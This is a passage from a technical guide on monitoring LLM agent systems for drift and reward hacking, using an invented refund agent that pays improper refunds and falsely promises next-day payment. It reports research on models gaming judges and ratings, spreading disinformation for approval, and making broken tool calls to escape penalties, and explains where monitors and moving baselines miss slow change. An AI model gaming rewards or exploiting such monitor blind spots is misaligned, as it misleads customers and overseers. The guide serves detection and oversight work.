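The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The retailer can average the vectors of all first-week answers to a probe, do the same for this week's answers, and compare the averages.

If the similarity drops from 0.97 to 0.85, the replies have changed, but the drop does not show how. A new greeting can lower the similarity even if every decision stays the same. A reply that approves a refund and one that refuses it can have very similar vectors because they share most of their words. Rath also suspects that embeddings capture subtle changes in meaning less well than human readers do. The measure is useful for finding conversations that someone should read, but it is a poor way to count improper refunds.

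### Shares of tools and decisions

Tool calls and decisions fall into categories, so the retailer can compare their shares directly. Let pᵢ be the share of category i in the baseline, qᵢ its share this week, and mᵢ the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two weeks have no category in common. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 instead. The population stability index, which banks use to check whether their loan applicants have changed, is

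PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

As a rule of thumb, credit scoring analysts often treat index values above 0.25 as a large shift. The index becomes infinite if a category disappears or a new one appears, so analysts usually replace zero shares with a very small number. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite in these cases, which makes it suitable for monitoring agents that adopt new tools.

The table applies both measures to the first and twelfth weeks of the refund example.

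| Runs compared | Refund paid, week 1 | Refund paid, week 12 | JSD | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ineligible requests | 6.7% | 33.3% | 0.086 | 0.52 |
| All 10,000 runs | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The same change is clear among the ineligible requests but doesn't show up when measured across all runs. Two samples of 300 with the same true rate would show a divergence of about 0.001 on average, so 0.086 is far more than chance would produce.

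Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, used the divergence to detect a change that broke no rule. In a 300-step simulation, an agent chose among six permitted tools. Two harmless reading tools made up 72% of its calls in the first 50 steps but only 26% in the last 50, as the agent shifted to writing and sending. A filter for forbidden tools found no violations in either period, while the divergence from the baseline rose from 0.15 to 0.24. Because the score was already 0.15 in the opening period, before anything had shifted, a team that expected a stable agent to score near zero would have raised an alarm at once.

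Agents vary from run to run even when nobody has changed them. In *AgentMark* (2026), repeated runs of the same agents on the same tasks diverged by 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step. Over whole runs, the divergence averaged 0.18 in one set of tasks and 0.46 in another, because small early differences led to different later steps. These figures compare individual tasks and would be lower for weekly totals, but they still show why nobody can reuse a threshold from another system.

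A badly chosen threshold can also disable the alarm. In *Qualixar OS* (2026), software for coordinating agents, a judge model loses its vote when its scores diverge from their original distribution by more than 0.877, a figure from an earlier paper. If the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms, it can never be that large. With base 2, it would exceed 0.877 only if the new scores barely overlapped with the old ones. The retailer should instead compute the divergence between many pairs of random samples from its baseline period and set the threshold above nearly all of those values.

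### The order of actions

Two runs can use the same tools equally often but in a different sequence. Suppose the refund agent used to look up the order, check the policy, pay the refund and reply, but now pays before checking the policy. The tool shares are identical, so the divergence between them is zero.

Edit distance picks this up. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Here the distance is 2, because one can delete the policy check and insert it again after the payment. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives

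d / max(|a|, |b|) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

where d is the distance and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two sequences. The value ranges from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with no matching step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, draws the same distinction for a refund agent, between how often it takes each type of action and the order in which it takes them. The order also determines what has already happened if something interrupts the run halfway.

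The retailer can measure the distance from each run to the most similar baseline run for the same type of request, then average these distances over the week. The average will rise when the agents start to act in ways unlike any in the first week, but also when a supplier splits one tool into two. The edit distance counts every change equally, so skipping the policy check adds no more to it than looking up an order twice.

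Intermediate steps can reveal a change well before results do. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) examined an agent that selected people from a contact database while receiving messages that pressed it to widen the selection. The agent knew the purpose of the task in the runs the paper describes. In all 15, it made at least one search that dropped a required restriction, but it contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. Someone monitoring only completed actions would have seen the problem in 13% of runs instead of 100%. For the retailer, a search for precedents that leaves out the purchase date would be a similar early sign, though it does no harm by itself.

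### Drift within a conversation

That agent changed under pressure within a single run, without ratings or stored precedents. Much of the research on drift concerns this shorter timescale, where the baseline is the start of the conversation or the task as the user first stated it.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, introduces the Intent Drift Score as a measure of how far a long dialogue has strayed from what the user wanted. According to the abstract, the score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals and has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. The abstract gives no formula, so an operator cannot compute the score from it or check how the score would behave under many weeks of feedback.

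### Control charts and a slow rise in refunds

A single comparison shows how far one week is from the baseline. A control chart plots the measure over time, with limits that show how much movement chance can explain.

Suppose improper refunds rise more slowly than in the example so far. The retailer checks 500 refund runs a week against the 30-day rule. At the start, 2% are improper, and the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. The figures below are expected values, without random variation.

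Comparing each week with the one before does not reveal the rise. The rate increases by 0.1 points a week, but the difference between two weekly samples typically varies by about 0.9 points by chance. A longer rise is no easier to detect this way, because the weekly increase stays the same size.

Comparing each week with a frozen baseline works better. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a weekly rate, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), or 0.626 points. A common choice is to set the limit three standard errors above the baseline:

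2% + 3 × 0.626 = 3.88%

The rate crosses this limit in week 19, when it reaches 3.9%. The chart gives no signal before then, even though the rate is above 2% every week.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, uses this information. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that it keeps a running total of deviations from the target and can therefore detect small, lasting shifts much faster. Each week, the retailer takes the measured rate xₜ, subtracts the baseline rate μ₀ and an allowance k, and adds the result to the total:

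Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

The allowance keeps small random deviations from adding up. The total never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks cannot offset a later rise. With an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of five standard errors (3.13 points), the chart develops as follows.

| Week | Improper refunds | Change from previous week | Cumulative sum | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 0.0 | None |
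| 8 | 2.8% | 0.1 | 0.6 | None |
| 10 | 3.0% | 0.1 | 1.5 | None |
| 12 | 3.2% | 0.1 | 2.8 | None |
| 13 | 3.3% | 0.1 | 3.6 | Cumulative sum above 3.13 |
| 19 | 3.9% | 0.1 | 10.5 | Weekly rate above 3.88% as well |

The cumulative sum raises the alarm six weeks earlier, when one refund run in 30 is improper instead of one in 26. In practice, its lead will be smaller because real weekly rates vary by chance, and a single unlucky week can push the rate over 3.88% long before week 19. With 500 runs a week, the odds are slightly better than even that this has happened by week 12. Chance also tends to bring the cumulative alarm forward, but by less. The cumulative signal builds up over several weeks, so it is harder to dismiss as one bad week.

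The allowance, 0.8 standard errors here, also affects when the chart alarms. According to SigmaXL, which makes statistics software, the usual value is 0.5, though some statisticians recommend larger values to avoid false alarms. With 0.5, the chart would alarm in week 11. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for these charts, also covers counts, such as the number of improper refunds.

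### Settings do not transfer between models

Alarm rules tuned on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift.

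The monitor's design was part of the problem. It averaged over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. Another detector in the same study never raised an alarm because its code left out part of a formula. Correcting the code changed none of the study's conclusions, but an operator with the same bug would see no alarms and assume the system was working properly.

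The retailer can guard against this by testing its chart on a copy of the baseline data with some refusals changed to payments. If the changes raise the payment rate from 2% to 4% and the chart raises no alarm over months of data, it is useless, whatever its formula. The retailer should repeat the test after every model change, using a fresh baseline for the new model.

### Fixed and moving baselines

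Many monitoring tools compare each week with an average of recent weeks. This avoids alarms about changes that everybody has got used to, but it can hide slow change completely. In the refund example, the current rate is 0.45 points above the average of the previous eight weeks in week 10, and still is in week 50, when 7% of the refund runs are improper. Because the gap doesn't grow, it never crosses a limit of three standard errors.

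*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this trade-off in a simulation. Five agents based on GPT-4o-mini asked one another questions and stored the answers in memory. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. At each step, the researchers reduced the state of the whole group to one number and plotted it on a chart.

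The chart raised repeated alarms when its limits were fixed from an early period, although the agents were only learning. Most of these alarms stopped when the limits were recalculated from the previous 200 steps. The researchers then made one agent reply with a set phrase instead of the answer, increasing how often it did so to 75% of the time. When this increase took 10 steps, the chart with moving limits detected it. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the change and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level.

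The researchers also prove that a monitor with a moving baseline can detect a sudden, lasting change only for a limited time. Once every observation in the window comes from after the change, an alarm is no more likely than before the change. A cumulative sum has the same weakness if its baseline moves. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

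Their slow agent was a programmed attacker, not an ordinary agent that had learned from ratings. This matters little for the chart, which would respond the same way to a slow rise from any cause. The retailer can run one chart with a moving baseline for sudden changes and another with a fixed baseline for slow ones, but it has to accept that the fixed chart will sometimes raise an alarm about an improvement.

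### The Agent Stability Index

An operator with a dozen such measures may want a single number. Rath proposed one in January 2026, the Agent Stability Index. It has twelve components in four categories, and each component runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability. The index is a weighted average:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

Each letter is the mean of three components.

| Category | Weight | What the three components measure | Index if all three are 0 and the other nine are 1 |
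|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.70 |
| Tool usage (T) | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; values passed to each tool | 0.75 |
| Coordination (I) | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handoff; whether agents keep to their own kind of task | 0.75 |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Length of replies; new types of error; human interventions | 0.80 |

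The first 20 interactions of each workflow serve as the baseline. The monitor computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

The last column of the table shows how averaging can hide a failure in one category. The index is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.75 when agents stop agreeing, handoffs break down and no agent keeps to its task, but everything else stays perfect. The alarm requires a value below 0.75, so it doesn't go off. The same is true if tool use changes completely. Only a collapse in response consistency can trigger the alarm by itself.

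A single component has even less influence. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but if its score drops to 0 and the other eleven stay at 1, the index is still 0.93. In practice, several components would probably change together, but few would change in the refund example. The replies keep their length, no new errors appear, no human steps in, and the reviewer agrees with the refund agent more often, which the index counts as good coordination.

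The retailer could still use the twelve components as a checklist and give each its own chart and limit. It would have to work out some details itself, including how to convert the chi-squared statistic and the message count to a scale from 0 to 1, because Rath gives no formula. The 20-interaction baseline is also far too short to capture rare behaviour.

All of Rath's results come from simulation. The best-known is a 42% fall in task success across 847 simulated workflows, from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. This fall depends on the simulation's assumptions about how drift develops and how much harm it does. Some passages are unclear about the source of the data, including a remark that they come from applications in financial services, but the methods describe only simulated workflows. The paper has a single author, an independent researcher.

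*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) nevertheless states that Rath "documents" the 42% reduction, though it mentions that the workflows were simulated, and it cites Rath's similar choice of measure as support for its own method. The shape of the decline is equally uncertain. Drift speeds up over time in Rath's simulation, whereas *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift in conversations as a process that levels off. Operators should measure their own systems before planning around either curve.

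### Change, improvement and misalignment

None of these measures distinguishes improvement from decline. The interviewing agent's reliability, for example, improved by 0.53 standard deviations in five months, and a divergence or an edit distance would have flagged that change as readily as a decline. In the refund example, the retailer can tell the direction of the change only because it counts refunds that break a written rule.

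Legitimate updates also trigger alarms. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, refunds between day 31 and day 60 will jump. A count of policy breaches avoids this false alarm if it applies the policy in force on the day of each request, but the tool and text measures will still shift. The retailer then has to record a new baseline for the updated system.

An operator that sets a new baseline after an approved change should keep the old one as well. Replacing the baseline after every approved change makes it a moving baseline, and ten small changes that each looked harmless may add up to one that nobody would have approved. Comparing the current system with the original baseline once a quarter and explaining the differences would reveal this.

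Finally, a baseline includes any faults that were present when it was recorded. The invoice agent with the wrong limit would score as perfectly stable, and the refund agent's first 20 improper refunds count as normal on every chart. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its alarms only to healthy runs, which helps if someone has already checked that those runs are healthy.

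*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses a different reference point, measuring how far an agent departs from the objective it was given. The retailer can do this for refunds by checking the purchase date against the 30-day rule. It has no such rule for whether a reply was honest or an explanation was helpful, so it needs a reference score for those.

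## Comparing the rewarded score with an independent one

Reward hacking raises the rewarded score without serving the goal, so its most direct sign is a rewarded score that rises while a reference score stalls or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score that a judge model gives an output as a sum:

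J = r + B + ε

Here r is the true quality of the output, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random error. Hacking occurs when the average B rises over time while the average r stays flat or falls. The same sum describes a customer's star rating of the retailer, which reflects how good the service was, a bonus for getting the money, and the customer's mood.

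J alone cannot reveal hacking, because a rise in B looks the same as a rise in r. A reference score J′ of the same output, on the same scale, has its own bias B′ and error ε′. Subtracting it gives

J − J′ = (B − B′) + (ε − ε′)

True quality cancels out in the gap between the two scores, and averaging over many runs removes most of the random error, leaving the difference between the two biases. If the reference scorer is merely stricter, the gap is large but constant, so the retailer should watch how the gap changes rather than its size. If the reference scorer shares the bias that the agents exploit, both biases rise together and the gap does not change.

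The gap can also widen while service improves, if ratings improve faster. The retailer therefore has to look at the reference score, r, as well as the gap.

### How the two scores come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in training. They used reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they had a reward model with six billion weights label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models against a small reward model and tracked the score from the large one.

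They plotted that score against the distance from the starting model. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. With d as its square root, the gain R in true reward followed one of two curves:

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest
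- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The small reward model's score kept rising after the true score had started to fall.

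Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000, a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

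More feedback data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the feedback data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit by about 41%. Letting the model move further than log M supports brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments where a reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for users, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

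An operator can't use these formulas to set an alarm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for another. None of these experiments involved agents with a growing memory, either. The shape of the curve still matters for the retailer's planning because both scores rise at first. If ratings and audit results both improve during a pilot, that is no reason to stop the audits.

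### A bias that the researchers planted

In ordinary training, nobody knows how the judge is biased, so B. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in a test environment they call CHERRL. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, and they trained the model on the total. The feature was a particular set of words, a friendly blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout.

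The researchers then followed two measures. The reward gap G(t) is the average difference between the score with the bonus and the score without it, over the N outputs at training step t:

G(t) = (1/N) Σ (J_biased − J_unbiased)

Because the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five earned it. Shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring outputs that contain the planted feature:

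M(t) = 100 × (high-scoring outputs with the shortcut) / (all high-scoring outputs)

An output counted as high-scoring if its total was at least 0.99. An answer with the shortcut needed a rubric score of only 0.49 to reach this, instead of 0.99. Shortcut prevalence therefore overstates how common the shortcut is overall, just as counting only the retailer's five-star conversations overstates the share of improper refunds. It is still useful for detecting when a habit spreads among the outputs that the loop reinforces.

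Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both smoothed measures passed a threshold. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common step as their estimate, with the earliest and latest as a range. Six of the eight combinations of task and bias produced hacking. In the other two, the model did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or to use the fixed layout on HealthBench, possibly because it rarely produced these features there and so rarely earned the bonus.

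Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It mostly began early for features that already tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. Blessings on HealthBench were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and hacking began at steps 460 and 478. With six runs, this pattern is only suggestive. For the word bias on HealthBench, hacking began sooner with larger bonuses, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

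Because hacking can start late, an operator should not relax after a quiet start. Hacking can also go unnoticed if the operator only compares scores with those at launch. On HealthBench's own test, the starting model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The model that learned self-praise fell to 36.1, but those that learned the favoured words and the blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the starting model, even though they had lost most of the possible improvement to hacking. The retailer has no copy of its system trained on clean feedback, so it should investigate if the reference score stalls while ratings climb.

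### Reading logs from early to late

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could date the onset without access to the clean score or the bonus. Their detector is a language-model agent with access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores. It can read outputs from any training step, count patterns and run its own analyses. They compared it with general-purpose coding agents and with a fixed monitor, which read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps.

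| Task and planted bias | Onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

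One table in the paper labels the HealthBench run with onset 460 as a word bias, but the detection results and the appendices describe it as self-praise.

The best version of the log-reading agent found hacking in all six runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. The layout run accounts for 82 of those steps, and there the habit spread so gradually that step 383 is still within the range. The coding agents also found hacking in all six runs, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. The fixed monitor missed three runs, and a second version that also had access to the scores missed the same three.

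The fixed monitor judged each sampled step by itself, which is a poor way to find this kind of change. On HealthBench, the planted word bias favoured closing phrases such as "feel free to ask". A reader who sees one medical answer that ends this way has no reason to object. But someone who compares answers from step 50 with answers from step 150 will notice that a once-rare closing has become common, and can then check whether it explains the higher scores.

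In its successful searches, the agent looked at outputs from the whole period, chose a feature that had become more common, counted it at widely spaced steps, and then read closely around the point where the count began to climb. A human auditor can use the same method. Skipping the middle of the period can lead to the wrong onset. In an exploratory run with a different model, the detector compared only the first and last steps, and it recognised the hacking but put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

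All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate. The planted habits left plain traces in the text, whereas misjudging which customers deserve a refund may leave none. The agent was also better at dating the hacking than at diagnosing it. In the HealthBench run with the word bias, it named longer answers as the mechanism, even though it cited the "feel free" phrase as evidence.

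Most importantly, Wang and colleagues could calculate G(t) exactly because they had added the bonus themselves, and they could check the detector against an onset they had measured. The retailer can do neither, but it can still test its auditors much as it tests its control chart, by inserting a harmless phrase into more and more of the five-star conversations in a copy of its logs and checking whether the auditors notice.

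### When an audience does the scoring

The retailer's rewarded score comes from customers, who can reward claims they have no way to check. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied this with models that wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winners. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. This process resembles a memory that keeps only highly rated runs, except that it changed the model's weights.

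For an independent score, El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm, including claims that contradicted the source. The clearest result comes from social media posts by Qwen3-8B. After training on the audience's choices and thoughts, the model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post gave 80. Human labels agreed with the disinformation check on 18 of 20 sampled posts.

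Misleading or harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. Both exceptions involve Llama-3.1-8B on social media. When trained with the same method as Qwen, it won 52.4% of its contests while its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When the researchers described the simulated audience by age, income and similar attributes instead of by biography, only 13 of 20 comparisons showed an increase. Competing for approval can make a model less truthful, but the effect depends on the model and the audience.

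The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more uniform than it was. For sales and elections, it pairs gains and harms that come from different models or training methods, while its social media figures all come from Qwen.

El and Zou also showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. One of their example sales pitches describes a watch case as silicone, although the product listing names no material. A shopper choosing between two descriptions cannot catch this without seeing the listing. A reference scorer therefore needs access to facts that the rater lacks. For the retailer, those facts are in the order database and the written policy.

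### Human audits

The most direct reference score in a running system comes from human auditors who check a random sample of runs. The auditors should not know when a run took place, how the customer rated it or which version of the agents produced it. An auditor who knows that a run is recent and that management is worried about recent quality may score it lower.

Wang and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to check that people could recognise the planted shortcuts. Five of them labelled the same 120 outputs, drawn in equal numbers from before, around and after each onset. They first practised on separate examples with a common definition of each label, then saw the outputs in random order, without the training step or the score. At least four of the five chose the same label in 101 cases, and all but one of the disagreements involved neighbouring labels. But the labellers knew which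 shortcut to look for. Auditors who judge whether an explanation was helpful will agree less often, and the retailer should measure how often they agree by giving some conversations to two auditors.

Each batch should also include some first-week conversations so that the retailer can correct for auditors who become stricter, as Zhang and Esposito did for their two reviewers.

The sample must also include runs that received no score, because a model can learn to take advantage of missing scores. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that it discarded training examples in which its coding model, Composer, called a tool incorrectly. A broken call therefore brought no penalty, and Composer learned to make one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since part of its reward depended on the edits it made. The retailer should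 therefore plot the share of runs without a rating next to the average rating, and audit those runs separately.

At six minutes each, 200 audits take 20 hours, so most teams will do them monthly or quarterly and need a faster check in between.

### Delayed outcomes

Some consequences of a run become visible only after the customer has rated it. The retailer could record whether the customer wrote again about the same problem within two weeks, whether the finance team reversed the refund, or whether the promised money arrived on time. User retention was the comparable measure in Pandey's recommender system, and it fell while clicks rose.

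These measures cost little and cover nearly every run, but they arrive late. If an outcome is measured after 60 days, runs from the past two months have no result yet, and the system may have saved thousands of new precedents in that time. Outside events also affect the measures, such as a courier strike that makes many customers write twice.

A delayed outcome can also have the same flaw as the original rating. A customer who receives a refund against policy may well buy again, so if the retailer used repeat purchases as its reference score, improper refunds could raise both scores. Finance reversals avoid this problem if someone in finance checks the refunds, because reversals depend on the policy rather than on the customer's satisfaction.

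### A judge of different origin

A second judge model can score far more runs than human auditors can. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this while training models to meet written criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the same answers to questions outside the training set. Sonnet cost about 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for daily training but not for occasional checks.

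On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, which widened the gap from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge can be wrong too, so Yang and colleagues rely on the change in the gap, not its size. But the gap could also change because the judge's errors shift with the model's style, so they also examined which criteria the training judge credited too generously and how the model's answers had changed. They found signs of templates that met the criteria on the surface.

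In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three judges from different companies and a more sensitive measure. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Because the measure counts only new credits, it excludes what the model could already do and shows what the loop is currently reinforcing. The retailer could similarly audit the types of reply that have recently begun to earn five stars.

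The panel's results also showed that changing the judge does not fix a flawed rubric. When the three companies' models graded answers against the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original, even when it had learned from the stronger judge. When strong judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which earned credit under the rubric, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubric-based judges all missed this decline because the criteria did not capture it. Similarly, if the retailer's two judges use the same checklist, and it covers whether the agent apologised and gave a refund date but not whether the date is true, neither judge will mark down a false date.

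A reference judge can also reward the same feature that was exploited. Wang and colleagues ran their six hacked models on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a judge model compares pairs of answers. The starting model had scored 10.3, and four of the hacked models scored between 9.5 and 10.7. One of these four, which had learned self-praise on VerInstruct, scored 10.5 even though its score on a strict instruction-following test had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

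The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same features as the biased judge, but they did not test this. The scores of the other two hacked models fell to 7.0 and 8.5. The score of the model trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias also fell to 8.5. A team that relied on Arena-Hard would have passed four hacked models and suspected a clean one.

The retailer's second judge should therefore come from another supplier, work from different instructions and have access to the order record and the policy. It should not have access to the shared memory, which contains hundreds of late returns that ended in a refund. Even so, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak and the strong training judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Using a different supplier and different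 instructions reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them, so the second judge's scores need regular comparison with human audits.

A reference score stops being independent when people optimise against it, even if the agents never have access to it. If the retailer tries five versions of its instructions each month and keeps the one with the best audit score, the audit becomes part of a slow feedback loop. The retailer can keep one measure independent by setting aside some audits and not using them to choose instructions.

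### The refund example with an audit

The following figures are invented. The retailer audits a random sample of rated refund runs. Auditors mark each run from 0 to 1 on whether the decision followed the policy and whether everything the agent told the customer was true. The retailer converts the star ratings to the same scale, with one star as 0 and five stars as 1.

By the twelfth week, the refund agent not only pays for late returns but has also started telling customers that their money will arrive the next day, although a transfer takes five days. Most customers are pleased with the answer and leave their rating within hours.

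| | Week 1 | Week 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Average audit score | 0.77 | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.15 | +0.14 |

The 80 additional improper refunds explain part of this. If each one changes a rating from two stars to five, they raise the average rating over 1,500 refund runs by 0.04. If each one loses a full mark in the audit, they lower the average audit score by about 0.05. The false promises account for the rest.

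To rule out chance, the retailer subtracts the audit score from the rating for each audited run. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. With 200 audits, the average gap in either week has a standard error of

0.30 / √200 = 0.021

and the change between the two weeks has a standard error of

√(0.021² + 0.021²) = 0.030

The rise of 0.14 is about 4.7 standard errors, which chance would produce only a few times in a million. With 50 audits in each week, the same rise would be 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but weak if the retailer makes many such comparisons. A rise of 0.03 would need about 1,800 audits in each week to reach three standard errors, so audits on this scale will detect only large divergences.

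The fall in the audit score should be tested separately, because the gap can widen without it. If ratings had risen by 0.15 and audit scores by 0.01, the gap would have widened by the same 0.14, but the agents might only have become more pleasant to deal with. If the audit scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the fall of 0.08 is 3.2 standard errors, so quality very probably declined.

To look for the cause, the auditors can compare five-star conversations from week 12 that have low audit scores with five-star conversations from weeks 1, 4 and 8. They notice the late returns at once because the order record shows the purchase date. They take longer to notice the promise of money by tomorrow, since each reply sounds like good service. They can then use a text search to count the promise in every conversation. Suppose it appears in 4% of five-star refund conversations in week 1, 6% in week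 4, 17% in week 8 and 31% in week 12. This share is the retailer's version of shortcut prevalence, and it places the start of the change between weeks 4 and 8. The retailer can then search its log for the precedents that the refund agent began to read in those weeks.

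## Measuring the group as well as each agent

Each agent's error rate can stay the same while the whole system gets much worse. Suppose the refund agent makes the wrong decision in 10% of runs, and the reviewer, judging the same requests, is also wrong in 10%. A wrong decision reaches the customer only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs.

But the two agents may run on the same model and read the same memory, so they tend to go wrong on the same requests. Let p be the error rate of each agent and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then

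P(both wrong) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. More than six times as many wrong decisions get through as with ρ = 0, but an auditor who scores each agent separately would still find an error rate of 10%.

The table shows what happens in 1,000 runs at different correlations. Each agent can only pay or refuse, so two agents that are both wrong also agree.

| Correlation | Both right | Agents disagree | Both wrong | Agreement rate | Agreed decisions that are wrong |
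|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 180 | 10 | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 837 | 126 | 37 | 87.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 864 | 72 | 64 | 92.8% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% |

Agreement and undetected errors rise together. If the retailer sends disagreements to a member of staff, that person's workload falls from 180 cases to 72 at a correlation of 0.6. A team watching agreement and workload would probably conclude that its agents had learned to work together. The same change would also raise the agents' score on the Agent Stability Index.

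### How often models share errors

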